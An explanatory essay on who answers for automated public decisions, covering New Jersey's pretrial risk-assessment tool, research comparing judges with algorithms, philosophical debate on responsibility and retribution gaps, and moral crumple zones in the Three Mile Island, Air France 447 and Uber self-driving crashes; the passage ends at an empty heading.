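# Accountable humans and blame in automated public decisions

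## What does it mean for an official to answer for a decision?

Governments use software in deciding whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, whether a claimant keeps a benefit, whether a social worker investigates a family, and whom the police stop. The software may compute a score, recommend an action or settle the case outright. Usually a named official still signs the result and is accountable for it, meaning the official must explain and justify the decision to a body that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. The reason for this arrangement is less clear when the software predicts at least as well as the official does. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in bail hearings, where a court can later check whether a released defendant came back for trial or was arrested again.

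### A bail decision in New Jersey

In January 2017 New Jersey largely gave up money bail. According to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, one in eight jail inmates before the reform were there because they could not pay bail of $2,500 or less. Judges now decide on release by weighing risk, with help from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring formula developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy. The formula uses nine facts about a defendant's age and record to score, from one to six, the chance of missing a court date and the chance of a new crime. A second program converts these predictions into a recommendation to release the defendant, release with conditions such as weekly reporting, or detain. A judge's departure from the recommendation is called an override.

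On April 5, 2017, state police arrested a man with a felony record for possessing a gun. A judge released him the next day. Three days later, according to the murder charge against him, he shot and killed Christian Rodgers, who was 26. He pleaded not guilty. His risk scores are not public. The victim's mother, June Rodgers, alleged that they were low, while the public broadcaster WHYY, in *Mother of slain N.J. man blames computer program for his shooting*, inferred a medium risk from the recommendation that he report weekly to court staff. WHYY also reported that a New Jersey judge can jail a defendant before trial only if the prosecutor asks, and that this prosecutor had not asked. June Rodgers blamed the algorithm. She sued the former governor, another state official, the foundation and one of its former executives, but not the judge.

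### Actor, forum, consequences

People use "accountable" to praise officials as well as to describe them. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people admire in an official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call the official to account. An official may have the virtue without being subject to the mechanism, or vice versa.

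*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines the mechanism of accountability in terms that can serve as a checklist. It involves an actor, here the judge, and a forum, which may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has a formal or informal obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. An appeals court's review of a release order meets all these conditions. The court reads the judge's reasons, tests them, and can reverse the order, and Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the consequences.

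Scholars disagree about whether the last element, consequences, is necessary. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens disagrees because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even one the forum never uses, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the broader word "consequences" because an ombudsman, for example, often gets results without the power to punish, and because having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can hurt as much as a fine. Consequences can be formal, such as dismissal, damages or prosecution, or informal, such as public disgrace. The part of accountability that consists of giving reasons and answering questions is called answerability.

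Publishing a formula does not satisfy this definition on its own, because it does not oblige anyone to defend the formula before a forum that could do something about it. Bovens calls this kind of openness transparency, and treats it as a precondition of accountability. The criminologist Richard Berk told WHYY that an algorithm comes with code anyone can inspect, whereas the human brain is a black box. He has a point about judges, but open code provides only transparency.

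### Four meanings of "responsible"

Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands": a public decision passes across so many desks that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. The New Jersey release involved a legislature, a foundation, a court administration, a prosecutor and a judge. To say that one of them was "responsible" for it could mean any of these things:

- Causation: the person's act or omission helped to bring the harm about.
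- Answerability: the person owes others an explanation.
- Blameworthiness: the person deserves blame.
- Liability: the person must pay or can be punished.

In ordinary cases all four tend to fall on one person, so they are easy to confuse. Here they did not. The gunman, whoever he was, caused the death most directly, but the release order, the prosecutor's silence and perhaps the scores also contributed. Judge Glenn Grant, then the acting administrative director of the state's courts, gave the public explanation, telling WHYY that the courts had always meant the PSA as a tool and never as an automatic decision. The court administration then changed the software to recommend detention for anyone facing a serious gun charge.

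No one June Rodgers sued was held liable. In *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed her claims, mainly because a risk formula is information and not a "product" under the state's product liability law. The court also reasoned that a judge's complete discretion to reject the recommendation stands in the way, "in every case", of proving that the toolmaker caused the harm. On appeal, Circuit Judge Krause (2020), in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, upheld the dismissal on the product question and left causation undecided. The judge who ordered the release is immune from damages, because American law gives judges that immunity for their judicial acts.

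Blame is the hardest of the four to place. Trystan Goetze's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, sets out a common philosophical view that a person is responsible for something only if he or she controlled the actions that caused it and could know what those actions would do. The judge could not have jailed the man without a request from the prosecutor, and so lacked control over detention. Yet the district court relied on judges' control over release to explain why the foundation could not be the cause. An official's discretion can thus protect everyone else from legal responsibility even when that discretion is quite limited in practice. If the public had blamed this judge, the case would have resembled what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which blame falls on a human who had little control over an automated system.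 Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no human seems to meet the conditions for blame.

### From advice to automatic decision

How much an official controls depends partly on how work is formally divided between the official and the software. At one end of the scale, the official works without software. Next come systems that supply only a prediction, then systems that add a recommendation. The economist Alex Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, distinguishes the two because a recommendation points to a particular choice. New Jersey's system supplies both. Tighter designs make it harder to depart from the recommendation. In the large mid-Atlantic city studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), judges may override for any reason, but the pretrial officers who prepare the file may propose an override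 only in specified situations and with a supervisor's approval. Further along, the software's output takes effect by default, and a person reviews it only if somebody complains. At the far end, the software decides alone. Goetze's example is a loan application that a program approves or refuses from a credit score. A student who would have qualified for a special offer cannot mention being a student if the form has no place for it.

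An official's formal position is weak evidence of who really decides. An official who lacks the time, information or authority to change the result is only a nominal overseer. The mid-Atlantic judges were more than that, since they overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, even though their hearings usually lasted less than five minutes and they generally made up their minds from the file beforehand.

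### Do the overrides help?

The debate about what such officials are for usually assumes that the software predicts the relevant outcome at least as well as the official does. Angelova and colleagues tested whether the judges' overrides improved on the algorithm, using 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The setting suits this test because the law gave the judges a single aim, which was to release most defendants while limiting pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests). The judges could consider only factors that bore on that risk.

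A lenient judge and a strict one will have different misconduct rates even if they are equally good at spotting risk. The economists therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants in 100, the comparison was with a rule that released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The measure of the judge's discretion is then

misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released.

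A positive number means the judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking made things worse. A judge who follows the ranking scores zero, however many people they choose to release.

The second term is hard to estimate because judges jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released, and nobody can observe what those people would have done if free. Using only the defendants who were released would bias the estimate, since judges chose them. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges roughly at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. The economists took all defendants at or below a given risk score and plotted, for each judge, the share released against the misconduct rate among those released. They drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to where a judge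 would release everyone. The line's height there estimates the misconduct rate if the whole group were released, including the people judges actually jailed. They repeated this at each cutoff to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate for every release rate in the data.

They estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion. On average the judges raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Some 69 percent did worse than a rule that released the same share of defendants at random, though that figure has a standard error of 14 points. The actual misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9 percent, and the estimated rate if the court had released everybody was 14.7 percent. (That is a rate per person released. Releasing everybody would still have produced more misconduct in total.)

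The method relies on extending a line beyond most of the data. When the economists extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that, the share doing worse was still at least 87 percent. The share was 91 percent when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, since judges may have cared more about violence, for example, than missed hearings. A more sophisticated machine-learning model, built from the same inputs as the city's simple points system, did better than 95 percent of the judges.

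The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the city's algorithm. Judges likely to be good and judges likely to be bad overrode it at similar rates and used the facts in the formula in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information the formula left out. The weaker judges held an out-of-state address or a missing telephone number against defendants, though neither predicted much, and gave too little weight to warning signs that did. After a hearing in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a grave violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate dropped by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported putting more weight on mental health, addiction and money, and less on race. Human judgment can therefore add accuracy to a risk score, but in this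 court it seldom did, and the estimates are too noisy to say reliably which judges beat the algorithm.

Evidence from one city cannot establish the premise in general, and a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, points the other way. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 hearings in which chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation. Seeing it did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. Following it mechanically would have produced worse decisions than the judge made alone, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. The two studies may conflict partly because they used different measures. In the cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the PSA recommended cash bail about 36 percent of the time and the judge imposed it 25 percent of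 the time. Ben-Michael and colleagues included this greater severity in their evaluation, whereas Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared only the ranking of defendants. A tool that ranks defendants well but recommends cash bail too often could therefore do well on the second measure and badly on the first.

Where to draw the line is a choice about how many people to jail needlessly to prevent one crime, and better prediction can't settle it. The outcome data are also flawed because arrest records miss unreported crime and depend on where police look. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on courts and finds mixed results when researchers compared judges with algorithms, and at most modest effects when courts gave judges the scores. It also notes that most tools in use are old-fashioned statistical checklists, so one tool's poor performance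 is weak evidence about what better software could do. The premise is best taken as true of some tools and tasks, and likely to become true of more.

### What else the official might supply

Where an algorithm is more accurate than most judges, accuracy cannot justify leaving the final decision to those judges, but people have long defended human decision-makers on other grounds. A slide from a 1979 IBM presentation warned that computers must never make management decisions because they cannot be held accountable. Goetze similarly argues that even the most accurate present systems will sometimes err, and that someone needs to be accountable when they do.

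Answering for a decision could mean several things. A judge who signs a decision based on an automated prediction might be there to give the defendant reasons and to hear objections that the form has no box for. The judge might be there to have something to lose, in the hope that this leads to more care. Or the judge might be a blame absorber, someone whose position draws anger away from the system and the people who chose it. The defendant has an obvious interest in the first role, but it is less clear who benefits from the last. If the judge's own judgment doesn't improve the prediction, which of these roles does the judge fill by signing?

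## Why do people want a person, and not a machine, to be responsible?

People may want a human decision-maker for at least four reasons. A human can explain a decision and listen to the reply, can fear punishment, and can deserve it. Some people also feel that the state shows contempt for someone when it jails them or stops their income without any human having decided to. Some of these reasons require a person to be involved in each individual case, while others require only that the right person exists somewhere in the organisation.

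### What a person can offer

*Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* treats the demand for an answer as a natural response to harm. Someone hurt by a friend's carelessness wants the friend to recognise the harm, apologise and act differently in future. Software can supply a small part of this. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) discusses programs that explain a decision after making it, for example by naming the fact that counted most or the change that would have reversed the result. A claimant might learn this way that she lost a benefit because she missed an appointment. If she was in hospital at the time, a fuller list of factors won't help her. She needs someone who can understand the excuse and has the power to restore the payment.

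The responsible person does not have to sign every decision. An appeals officer who sees only disputed cases is enough, if claimants can reach the officer before they run out of money. A later appeal is not enough in bail cases, because a defendant jailed by mistake loses liberty at once and may lose a job within days. A human should therefore hear the defendant's reply before any detention order, in every case where the state seeks one. Defendants who are released unconditionally do not need this protection.

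The person who answers for a decision may also be someone who didn't make it. *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) argues that people can make themselves morally answerable for harm an AI system causes, even after the harm has happened. Judge Grant did something similar in New Jersey when he explained the courts' use of the PSA to reporters, although he had not ordered the release.

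The threat of punishment deters people because they have things to lose. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that public agencies depend on this. Officials dread prison because they value their limited time, and they value their rank partly because their families' security depends on it. Software has no such stake, but even human officials seldom face a penalty for a single bad outcome. Schmitz and Bryson describe a bargain in which civil servants give up much of their discretion in exchange for little or no blame when their decisions follow the rules.

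A penalty can prevent errors only if it threatens someone who can prevent them. When a formula is at fault, that person is usually the manager who chose it, set its cut-off or skipped the tests. The official who signs hundreds of its results may be unable to tell which are wrong. Deterrence therefore requires a responsible person in the organisation, but it requires one for each decision only where that person can recognise a mistake.

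Retributivism differs in holding that wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to their wrongdoing, whether or not the punishment does any good. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher counts people as culpable in this sense if they intended a harm, were recklessly indifferent to it or were grossly negligent. Signing a decision doesn't in itself meet any of these conditions. If a judge reads an accurate score with care and releases a man who then kills somebody, the judge has done nothing to deserve punishment. Requiring a human in every case gives the public someone to punish, but it doesn't make that person guilty. Desert is therefore a poor reason to create the human's role, though it is a good reason to punish anyone who does wrong in it.

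The argument from respect comes mainly from the ethics of war. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) holds that an army owes its enemies at least this much: someone must accept responsibility, or be open to being held responsible, for the decision to kill them. Killing people without this, he argues, treats them like vermin. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why they made the decision. A bail or benefits decision is less grave, but a jailed defendant could make the same complaint if nobody in the state is responsible for the decision to jail them.

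This kind of respect may not require a human to look at every case. Sparrow accepts that sometimes nobody will be responsible for an accident in war, but objects to weapons that make this typical. He might be satisfied if a minister publicly adopted a benefit rule and defended its effects on people. That seems enough when a computer calculates a pension from a person's age and contributions. The case for having somebody look at the person first is stronger for detention before trial, which rests on a guess about what that person will do. But this is an intuition, and Sparrow's argument about war doesn't establish it.

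Schmitz and Bryson also draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that public agencies work well partly because their officials have different moral outlooks. The officials correct one another, question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle. An agency that replaced them all with one program would lose this variety, even if the program were fairer than the average official. Keeping it requires many people with some freedom to object, so having a single accountable minister isn't enough.

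### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have worried about a more basic problem, which is that there may be nobody for these demands to fall on. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from ordinary machines. A person who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The operating manual, or common knowledge in the case of candles, tells users what the device will do, and so gives them control over it. Matthias thinks that machines which learn in use upset this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

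1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if he or she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over the machine's behaviour.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they operate, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what they will do in a given situation.
3. It would therefore be unjust to hold the maker or the operator responsible for that behaviour.
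4. Society is not going to give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
5. Society therefore faces a growing class of harms for which, by traditional standards, nobody is responsible.

One of his examples is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times approach the best possible average, but it could not have foreseen or prevented this wait.

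Most of the tools that courts use do not fit the second premise. The PSA's formula is fixed, so its designers can predict what score any defendant will get, though not which defendants with a given score will miss a court date. Matthias would not accept an error rate as a substitute for that knowledge. He remarks that even if 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance, there is no guarantee that a particular lift will.

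He is right about the individual case, but a public agency also makes decisions that cover thousands of cases at once. Officials who choose a cut-off for detention can estimate how many harmless people it will send to jail, and they could choose another cut-off. They know and control enough to answer for that choice, even if they can't name the people it will hurt. If an agency bought software that kept learning from new cases, individual results would be harder to foresee, but the agency would still have decided to let it learn.

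Courts have adopted an arrangement that Matthias dismisses in a footnote, in which a human expert can check a program's output and take responsibility for it. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places without a senior pathologist. He calls having an expert check each diagnosis a trivial solution, because nobody would need the program if an expert were available. Courts have both the program and an expert, the judge. Whether this closes the gap depends on whether the judge can really check the score. Matthias thinks supervision is impossible when a machine has better information than its operator or works too fast to follow. A bail judge usually has more information than the formula uses, but may have only a few minutes to consider it.

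Sparrow argues that there is a responsibility gap by ruling out each candidate for blame. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and they could not predict the choices of a system built to make its own. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer sent the aircraft but did not select the target. Sparrow argues that the aircraft itself could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that moves other people. If they punished it and then learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged the first one. No foreseeable weapon meets that test. Since a just war requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for its deaths, he concludes that armies should not use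 such weapons.

An army could declare the officer responsible anyway. Sparrow considers this the only way to satisfy the demand, but thinks it unjust to punish the officer for something he or she could not control. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are too young to bear the blame for what they do, but who choose their own actions, so their commanders do not fully control them.

Sparrow thinks that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but that a version of it returns if the human relies on a machine's account of the facts. His example is a fighter pilot who fires at an icon that a computer has labelled as an enemy. A judge who reads a risk score is in a similar but milder position, because the judge can consult a file, a defendant and a lawyer, while the pilot has no time to check the label. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode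 the recommendation often enough to show that they did not treat it as final. But if judges rely on a score they can't assess, punishing them for its errors would be unfair for the reason Sparrow gives.

### The retribution gap

Danaher thinks that writers on the responsibility gap have confused who should pay for a harm with who deserves punishment for it. Payment is the easier problem, because a legislature can make a company compensate the victim without proof of fault, or set up an insurance fund to do so. Neither arrangement settles who deserves punishment, because that depends on guilt.

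Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit to punish. As machines do more, they will cause more of the harm, but they lack the beliefs and intentions that guilt requires. Their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it, and in a large team each person's share of any blame will be small compared with the damage. So people will want to punish somebody when nobody deserves it, a mismatch he calls the retribution gap.

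He cites several kinds of evidence for the psychological claim. Anthropologists find practices of punishment in all human societies. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's norms even when they lose something by doing so. People also tend to set punishments by how blameworthy the offender was, even if they say they favour deterrence. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished and were not content with fines on banks. Most of this evidence concerns human wrongdoers, so extending it to software is a prediction. The banking case is the most useful because the public had an organisation to blame and still wanted to blame a person.

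Danaher warns that an unmet wish to punish may lead people to find a scapegoat, and that others may exploit the wish. Manufacturers, for example, could escape blame by designing robots that attract it. He is also wary of borrowing the military doctrine of command responsibility, which would make a company's senior managers answer for its robots as commanders answer for their troops. If the law announced this in advance, managers might take more care, and punishing them might be fairer. But the doctrine has a troubling history. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

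Besides scapegoating, Danaher warns that if courts repeatedly find nobody guilty where the public sees an obvious wrong, people may lose trust in the law and some may turn to vigilantism. He also thinks opponents of retribution could use such cases to argue for a system that aims to reduce harm. In his paper, he predicts what might happen but does not measure how often it does.

In public administration, the most likely scapegoat is the official whose name is on the decision, whom Danaher does not discuss. The official is easier to find than a programmer, and an agency that wants to keep its software has a motive to let people direct their anger at the official.

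The pressure to hold a person responsible should vary with the kind of error. When a defendant commits a violent crime after release, the victim's family can want the criminal punished and be right that the criminal deserves it. They may also be angry with the judge, but not for lack of anyone else who deserves punishment. That lack is more likely when software leads an agency to jail a harmless person or stop a lawful benefit, since no criminal has come between the decision and the harm. Mistaken detentions seldom come to light, whereas records can prove that an agency wrongly stopped a payment. Danaher's argument therefore fits benefits better than bail, even though bail produces more shocking headlines.

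### Is there really a gap?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* he argues that responsibility is a flexible practice that can take in new technology. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents his reasoning as a dilemma. Either someone can trace the harm to responsible humans, in which case there is no gap, or neither a human nor the machine is a fitting target for blame, in which case the demand for a culprit is mistaken and there is still no gap. More controversially, Tigard suggests that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines.

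This reply works well for many benefits decisions. If an agency stops payments with a program it knew was unreliable, no one may seem responsible at first, but an inquiry can read the correspondence and find out who approved the program and who ignored the complaints. The reply is weaker against Danaher, who agrees that the demand for someone to punish may be mistaken. He concedes that a strict retributivist would see no gap, since no guilty person is going free. He worries about what people will do when they want to punish someone and no one deserves it. Telling them that their wish is unfounded may not make it go away.

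Tigard also gives no clear account of why people should hold one another responsible as they do, according to *Find the Gap*. The paper agrees with him that people routinely act without full knowledge or control and still bear responsibility, so a lack of either isn't enough to create a responsibility gap. It suggests that the practice is justified because holding people responsible helps them become more responsible. On that view, questioning a benefits official about a bad decision is worthwhile even if the official only partly controlled it, because the official can learn from the exchange.

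Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps may exist but doubts that they matter much. He imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks and sends it out, where it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted what it would do, yet she is plainly to blame for failing to take care. Königs concludes that a machine's independence never excuses carelessness or malice. Anyone who believes in responsibility gaps must then describe a situation in which people took due care, the machine did harm, and the machine's independence makes those people blameless. He thinks nobody has yet described such situations clearly.

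If he is right, a gap can open only where people have been careful, so it cannot protect careless conduct. That answers the common worry that developers and operators will grow careless because nobody can justly blame them, fine them or make them pay. The answer is strong in a benefits case, because an agency that cuts people off with an untested formula has been careless, and the formula's complexity is no excuse.

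Königs's argument is less helpful in finding the careless person. Königs stipulates that the engineer designed, built and operated the vehicle alone, to set aside the problem of many hands, but governments seldom work like that. A vendor may assume that the agency will test the program, while the agency assumes that the vendor already has. Schmitz and Bryson argue that such arrangements, which they call "ethics sinks", result from design decisions about the software and the institution. They propose that agencies keep clear lines of human accountability leading up to elected representatives, and let staff who use AI verify that it works. If they are right, Königs's argument holds for an agency that has assigned these duties beforehand, but without such assignments everyone may agree that somebody was careless and still be unable to say who.

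Königs and Danaher also disagree about how much fault is enough. Königs thinks ordinary negligence deserves blame, while Danaher reserves retributive punishment for gross negligence or worse. A manager who ran some tests on a benefits program but missed an obvious one could deserve blame on Königs's view without deserving retributive punishment on Danaher's. The public may want much more than a reprimand if the mistake left thousands of families without money. Königs does not think policy should cater to retributive desires, but a minister under pressure might cater to them anyway.

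Bail is a clearer example of what Königs asks for, a harm that happens even though everyone was careful. The independence of a simple formula has little to do with it, however. Suppose a court has tested its tool and a judge has weighed the score carefully, but a man who would have come back for trial still spends two months in jail. Nobody was careless, so nobody should be blamed, and Königs can fairly say that there is no bad conduct to discourage. The man has no claim to see anyone punished, but he may still want to know why he was jailed and to have someone review the decision, and he has a good claim to an explanation. Königs discusses responsibility only as blame, so he does not address this request for answerability, which *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* identifies as the concern of other writers in the debate.

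Königs also replies to the argument from respect. He argues that an army can honour the people its weapons kill in other ways, such as with a monument or a minute's silence. Whether letting a machine decide is insulting depends on convention, and conventions can change. In his view, the most powerful way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might require autonomous weapons. This last point is strong when applied to bail, because defendants have little reason to feel respected by a judge who jails more harmless people than a formula would. But unlike the people a monument honours, a defendant or claimant can still contribute to the decision, and a ceremony can't make up for a government's refusal to listen.

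### Do people blame machines?

People seem able to blame machines as well as humans, which makes their demand for a human official harder to explain. Lima and colleagues review experiments in which people blamed algorithms for life-and-death choices in moral dilemmas, and blamed AI systems described as autonomous to a similar extent as humans. In one of Lima's earlier studies, people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. Lima and other co-authors also found that people want to punish automated agents for harm even though they doubt punishment would deter the agents or give them what they deserve.

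People can sincerely want to punish a machine and still find that doing so does not satisfy them. Danaher recalls an episode of the British sitcom *Fawlty Towers* in which a hotel owner thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. He doubts that relieving anger this way would be enough to close the retribution gap, and adds that a true retributivist should object to it as self-deception. The doubts of Lima's participants are consistent with this, since they wanted a punishment they did not expect to achieve anything.

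How much people blame a machine also depends on features that have little to do with guilt. Danaher cites an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. In another experiment, people assigned less responsibility to robots that looked less human. Lima and colleagues expect explanations to have the opposite effect on decision-making software. They adopt a philosophical account in which blame is a response to somebody's reasons, so a program that appears to give reasons may seem more like an agent and draw blame away from the company that built it. The delivery robot experiment is evidence against this prediction, but a robot explaining a delivery as it happens is quite different from a letter refusing someone benefits, so the experiment does not settle what would happen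 in a benefits office.

Lima and colleagues also fear that explanations will shift blame onto the people whom the software judges. Suppose a letter tells a claimant that she would have kept her benefit if she had filed a form a week earlier. That may be true, but it makes the loss look like her fault. She may have had no way of knowing the rule at the time, and the next version of the program may use a different one. Developers could exploit the impression that she had control to escape responsibility, so Lima and colleagues want binding regulation and software that people can understand from the start.

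These experiments measure reactions to harm, which are different from preferences about who should decide. Someone may blame a program for a wrongful detention and still prefer it to a judge who wrongly detains more people. Researchers can measure preferences separately with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between imaginary services that differ in several respects at once, such as accuracy, cost, speed and whether a human is involved. The choices show how much accuracy or speed people would give up to have a person involved. The result will depend on the role researchers give that person. A claimant who asks for a human may want an official to decide her case, or may accept a program as long as someone will hear her appeal, and researchers can't distinguish these preferences with a survey that offers only an official or a program.

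## What is a moral crumple zone, and how does one form?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can become a moral crumple zone, taking the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car protects the people inside by absorbing some of the force of a crash. Elish studied a reactor, an airliner and self-driving cars, but not government offices, where the pattern may be different.

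The idea grew out of earlier work on aviation. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) traced the technical, social and legal history of autopilots and cruise control, and found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as machines replaced more human action. American regulations still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft and the final authority on its operation. Elish reports that courts have consistently relied on this rule to decide who is liable, although on many flights the autopilot now does far more of the flying than the pilot.

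### How blame reaches the operator

Elish's cases share a sequence:

1. Designers move control from people to automation, often because automation is safer most of the time.
2. The law or the organisation leaves formal responsibility with the human nearest the controls.
3. The automation fails or hands control back, and the human has to act on poor information.
4. Officials and journalists describe the result as human error.

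At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, engineers had automated the safety systems and left the operators to supervise. The operators could still override the automation, so they could be blamed if they did. On March 28, 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as planned, but then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The backup supply could not get through because workers had left valves shut after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

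Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish points out that the blocked pipe had been causing trouble for weeks and that managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. These decisions were human errors too, but people mostly used "human error" to describe what happened in the control room.

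Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the night of May 31, 2009. Over the Atlantic, ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots took control without the computer protection that normally prevents dangerous manoeuvres on an Airbus. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. Pilots recover from such a stall by pushing the nose down, but the aircraft's warnings made this harder to work out. At extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The two pilots could also move their control sticks in opposite directions without either feeling what the other was doing. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

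French investigators listed several causes, including the ice, the way the aircraft gave feedback, gaps in training and the crew's response. American news outlets led with the crew's response. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, and Elish cites research showing that people lose skills when automation takes over. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be found to have failed.

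### The Uber crash

In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the safety driver's mistake was much easier to see. Uber was testing a self-driving Volvo, with Rafaela Vasquez at the wheel to take over in an emergency. One night in March, the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It registered that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only soften an unavoidable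 crash, and relied on the driver instead. Streetsblog USA (2019) reported that the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez had looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also found serious faults at Uber, which had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the camera footage that would have shown whether operators were watching the road. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that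 sets in when a machine usually works.

Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver, Vasquez, were still possible. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county's chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk. In a letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and sent the case back for further review. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020).

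The case ended without a trial in July 2023, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on one phone while the show played on another. One of them argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job had been to watch the road.

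Meyer (2019) reported in *Fortune* that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, which the state's governor had already ordered suspended. Within nine months of the crash, the company had changed much of what had made Vasquez's attention so important. By December 2018 it was testing on public roads elsewhere with two operators in each car, a system that alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away, and the Volvo's automatic braking available again. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, revised software braked in time to avoid Herzberg.

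### Was the blame misplaced?

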